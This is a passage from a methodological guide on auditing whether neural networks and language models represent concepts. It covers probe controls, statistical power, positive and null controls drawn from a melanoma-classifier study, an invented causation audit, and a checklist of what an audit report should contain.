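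A probe that scores only slightly above its control, or below it, doesn't prove that the concept is absent either. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed two Pythia language models through training. For two measures of sentence structure, probes scored below their controls at every checkpoint, but the gap narrowed steadily. The control scores hardly changed, so the gap narrowed mainly because the probe scores rose, and the models were apparently learning something about sentence structure throughout training.

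Shuffled labels also can't show whether a neural-network probe has assembled the concept itself, as it could in the earlier sarcasm example. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so the probe would fail on them and easily score higher on the real labels, even if the model never combined tone and event. The untrained-network and text-only baselines are a better check.

### Scores below chance

A score well below chance points to a fault in the procedure. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) tested 17 concepts in three language models, having set 0.05 AUC in advance as the smallest difference of interest. Linear probes and small neural networks both scored poorly on five concepts, including causation. Agarwal concludes that the representation itself limits performance. However, the average AUC for causation was 0.39, and three of the other concepts scored about 0.41. With 700 passages in each class, chance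 alone would rarely produce a score below 0.47.

A likely cause of the low scores is that the examples came in pairs. For causation, the researcher made a twin of each passage by removing words such as "because". If cross-validation puts one twin in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe learns to associate the passage's subject with the training twin's label, which is the wrong label for the test twin. Henry kept pairs together and found that logistic regression separated causal sentences very well. Agarwal's passages were much longer, so causation may have been harder to read from them, but the low scores aren't good evidence that the models are limited. The auditor should keep pairs on the same side of the split and treat a score far below chance as "not testable" until they have found the cause.

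### Repeating the search at every layer

An auditor who reuses a layer that worked for one model may test the wrong part of another. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared how two models of similar size represent programming constructs such as loops and imports. The signal specific to each construct peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but at layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B.

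Wilam's comparison also shows how a coarse readout can miss a concept. Wilam looked for neurons that were strongly active whenever a construct appeared, but not when its keyword appeared in another role, such as in a comment. For some constructs, Wilam found fewer than about 20 such neurons, and switching them off had no measurable effect. Logistic regression still distinguished the two uses with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of the Qwen model. Some of that accuracy may come from surrounding punctuation, since comments and quoted strings look different from working code. But the information was clearly available, and the neuron count missed much of it.

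### The smallest difference the test could find

Suppose the auditor has 100 held-out examples, half from each of two concepts, and tests one readout. If the readout only guesses, the probability of at least $k$ correct labels is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{100}\binom{100}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{100}.$$

This is 6.7% for $k=58$ and 4.4% for $k=59$, so a one-sided 5% test needs slightly more than 58% accuracy. According to *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, this calculation needs at least 100 examples to agree well with shuffling.

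A readout whose true accuracy is exactly 58% would miss the threshold about half the time. To pass four times in five, it needs a true accuracy $p$ of about

$$p \approx \frac12+\frac{1.645\times 0.5+0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt n},$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points below which 95% and 80% of a standard normal distribution lie. For $n=100$, $p$ is about 62%. By the earlier formula $\Phi(\Delta/2)$, that accuracy corresponds to a distance $\Delta$ of about 0.6, so a null result with 100 examples doesn't exclude centroids 0.6 standard deviations apart.

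| Balanced test examples | Accuracy needed to pass | True accuracy that passes four times in five | Distance between centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 63% | 69% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 58% | 62% | 0.6 |
| 400 | 54% | 56% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 53% | 54% | 0.2 |

These distances are optimistic because they assume that the auditor knows the true centroids. With $m$ training examples per concept and $d$ whitened dimensions, the expected accuracy is roughly

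$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2/2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2+2d/m}}\right).$$

For $d=128$ and $m=200$, centroids 0.6 apart would give accuracy of only about 56%. With 100 test examples, the smallest distance the auditor would detect 80% of the time rises from 0.6 to nearly 1.0. More test examples don't remove the error in the estimated centroids, so the auditor also needs more training examples.

Comparing averages directly can detect smaller differences than accuracy can, because accuracy records only which side of the boundary an example falls on, not how far away it is. The auditor can project the test examples onto the line between the training centroids and compare the two groups' average positions. With 50 examples of each concept and a known line, this detects a distance of 0.5 four times in five, whereas the distance must be 0.6 for accuracy to detect it as often. *Better-Than-Chance Classification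 for Signal Detection* (2016) calls accuracy tests remarkably inefficient for this reason. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) is less critical. It proves that the accuracy of linear discriminant analysis improves with sample size at the best possible rate when the covariance is known, but warns that the remaining loss can matter with few examples and many dimensions, which is common in audits.

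### The melanoma study and its controls

A power calculation accounts for random error but not for a faulty procedure. To detect a faulty procedure, the auditor needs positive controls (models or concepts known to contain the target of the search) and null models (known not to contain it). *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough example.

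Researchers wanted to know which visual features make image classifiers predict melanoma, a skin cancer. They took seven concepts from a checklist that dermatologists use, including pigmentation, visible blood vessels, a blue-white veil and signs of regression, where part of the lesion has faded. They then trained an image generator with a separate control for each concept. Moving a control from 0 to 1 changed the image, and they used the resulting change in a classifier's score to measure how strongly the classifier responded. Only four of the seven controls raised their own concept more than any other control did, and those four also changed other concepts.

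Before applying the method to melanoma classifiers, they tested it on control classifiers, each trained to detect a single known concept. They wrote the rule for passing into their code in advance: for each control, the dial for the trained concept had to produce the largest significant increase in at least three of four sets of starting images. The first two controls learned to separate pictures in the top quarter for a concept from those in the bottom quarter. The pigmentation control passed, but the veil control failed in all four sets, so the audit was not valid under this rule.

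The control was largely to blame. Hardly any of the pictures showed a veil, so the top and bottom quarters differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in blood vessels. The classifier had learned other features that occurred alongside the label, and the audit detected those.

Rahman and colleagues then built matched controls by pairing pictures that differed strongly in one concept but hardly in the other six. They trained four classifiers for each of the four concepts with working dials. They also repeated the test with labels from a second network, because the network that labelled the first controls had also labelled the generator's training pictures. They compared the dials with concept activation vectors, using a method that counts how often a small move along a concept's direction would raise the classifier's score.

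| Controls | Passed with dials | Passed with concept activation vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom quarters | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Matched pairs | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Matched pairs, labels from a second network | 12 of 12 | Not tested |

Concept activation vectors passed the faulty veil control because their examples came from the same flawed labels. Their weakness on the matched controls comes partly from the layers that Rahman and colleagues chose. In the last layers of two of the three network types, the direction that raises the class score is the same for every picture, so each run could only give a result of 0 or 1.

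The 12 of 12 result covers only three concepts. The fourth, regression, had 37 matched training pairs with the second set of labels, fewer than the required 50, so the researchers called it not testable and counted it as not passed. The four classifiers for each concept shared their training pairs, so the 16 successes are closer to four independent tests than to 16.

Rahman and colleagues started with one null model, a classifier trained on shuffled melanoma labels. Its largest response was only 2% of the melanoma classifiers' typical response, but its output barely varied from picture to picture. After they divided by that variation, the figure was 47%, above their limit of 25%. They trained 17 more null models and found significant positive effects in 13% of the tests. Four of the 18 would have passed as pigmentation controls. Another weakness was that the significance test treated the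 generated pictures as the independent units, although the conclusion was about classifiers.

A different measure worked better. It subtracts the largest effect of any other dial from the effect of the target dial, then divides the difference by the variation in the classifier's output. For pigmentation, blood vessels and pigment network, 23 of the 24 controls scored higher than every null classifier. The regression controls scored near zero, which supports the decision not to count regression as passed.

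The researchers then returned to the melanoma classifiers, where the pigmentation dial raised the score in all 15 trained on one dataset and all six trained on another. The average response was about four times that of the null classifiers in comparable units. The study is only partly confirmatory, because the researchers designed the matched controls after the first test had failed and chose the better measure after seeing results. But they fixed the rule for each set of matched controls before running that set, and they report the first test's failure.

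### Using such controls for centroid labels

In a nearest-centroid audit, a positive control can be as confounded as the concept under test. An auditor who uses "condition" against "contrast" as a control should match the sentences for length, subject and tense. Otherwise the search might succeed by detecting differences in subject, and its success would be weak evidence that it could find causation. The control should also have as many examples as the concept under test.

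Null results are much faster to produce here than in the melanoma study. Shuffling labels and recomputing centroids takes seconds, so the auditor can run hundreds of shuffles instead of 18. As in the study, the score should not depend on scale. One such score is the difference between the distances to the two nearest centroids, divided by the spread of that difference over the test examples.

The study's success rates don't apply to centroid labels, because Rahman and colleagues didn't test the nearest-centroid rule. They measured what changes a classifier's output, whereas centroid labels measure how its representations are arranged. Their controls would also be too easy a test of the rule, because a classifier trained only to detect pigmentation should separate the two groups in its last layer. In a language model, by contrast, causation is one of thousands of distinctions and may account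 for very little of the variance.

Better positive controls for a language model are similarly subtle distinctions that the same model clearly makes in its behaviour. The auditor can also plant a difference by assigning random labels and shifting one group's representations by a known distance. This shows how often the search finds a gap of that size, but not whether the auditor chose the right layer or good examples.

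Another option is to train a concept into a copy of the model, but the training can also leave traces unrelated to the concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), linear probes identified the hidden word of specially trained models with over 98% accuracy, even in some cases where the logit lens did not rank the word highly. But each label corresponded to a particular trained model, so the probes might have detected the model instead of the word. Training several copies for each word and testing the probes on copies excluded from their training data would distinguish between these explanations.

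A null model also has to fit the claim being tested. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) audited a skin-cancer classifier trained without any pictures that had an artificial microscope border. When the border often appeared alongside melanoma in the audit pictures, a linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to it, although the classifier can't have learned to rely on it. But the paper's own method still found the border in the classifier's early layers, because it was present in the input. This classifier is therefore a good null model for claims about what a model relies on, but a poor one for claims about what can be read from a model's layers.

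### Testing behaviour

If the search still finds nothing, the auditor should test whether the model can apply the concept. A model that reliably distinguishes causes from mere sequences in new sentences doesn't lack the distinction, even if the readouts don't show it. The test questions should vary in wording, and some should require the concept without naming it.

Readouts and questions limited to trained examples can make a model appear to apply a general rule when it doesn't. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* trained small language models on nouns that were each paired with a particular shape. A probe recovered the right shape for 99.2% of the trained examples, compared with 11.5% with shuffled labels, but the models failed to extend the pattern to new nouns.

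### An invented audit

In an invented example, an auditor has 900 sentences about order in time and 60 about causation. The nearest-centroid rule, using raw distances at layer 20 of a 36-layer language model, correctly labels only 5% of the held-out causal sentences. A colleague suggests writing that the model has no concept of causation.

The auditor writes down the test's rules before searching. The search covers 12 layers, the last token and the average over tokens, and all four readouts, which makes 96 scores. The distinction counts as found if the best score beats 95% of the best scores from 200 shuffles. The search must also find at least 80% of its positive controls and detect a planted gap of 0.8 standard deviations in at least 80% of trials. If it fails either check, the result is "not testable".

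Newly written sentences bring the sample to 500 per concept, on many subjects and without giveaway words such as "because". A second annotator checks the labels, and the auditor replaces the disputed sentences. The auditor uses 300 sentences per concept for training and 200 for testing, with all sentences on the same subject in the same set. With whitening to 128 dimensions, the centroid rule reaches 54% accuracy at layer 20. The best of the 96 scores is 56%, from logistic regression at layer 23. This is below the 57.5% threshold from the shuffles, so the auditor has not found the distinction.

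For positive controls, the auditor chooses ten other distinctions, such as condition against contrast, that the model gets right in at least 90% of direct questions. The search also finds one of them in an untrained copy of the network, so the words of its sentences must reveal the answer, and the auditor discards that control. The search finds eight of the other nine. That meets the rule, although with so few controls the true success rate could be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. In 200 trials with planted gaps of 0.8 standard deviations, the search finds 172. With gaps of 0.5, it finds only 36, so it could easily have missed a difference of that size.

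The auditor then asks the model 200 questions about new sentences, each on whether one event caused the other or only came first. The model answers 148 correctly, or 74%, far above the 56% that a single test with 200 questions requires. The model can therefore make the distinction to some extent, so the colleague's claim is wrong. The model may work out the difference only when a question calls for it, which the auditor could check by repeating the search on representations from after the question.

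The sentence in the report reads: "When the model read sentences without a question, our search of 12 layers did not find a distinction between causation and order in time, although it usually finds gaps of 0.8 standard deviations; the model drew the distinction in 74% of direct questions, so we do not claim that it lacks the concept."

### What the report must state

A reader can judge such a sentence only if the report also gives:

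- the definition of each concept, the source of the reference labels and the agreement between annotators;
- the number of training and test examples per concept, and which related examples stayed together when the auditor split or shuffled them;
- the model version, layers, token positions, distance measure and whitening method;
- the decision rule, when the auditor fixed it, and every later change;
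- every readout tried, with its settings and scores, including the failures;
- the number of shuffles, the scores they gave and the resulting threshold;
- the smallest gap the search could find, and how often it found a gap of that size;
- the positive controls, how the auditor matched them, and how many the search found, missed or could not test;
- the null models and their scores;
- the behavioural tests and any interventions on the representations;
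- the final claim, with the layers, positions, examples and tasks to which it applies.
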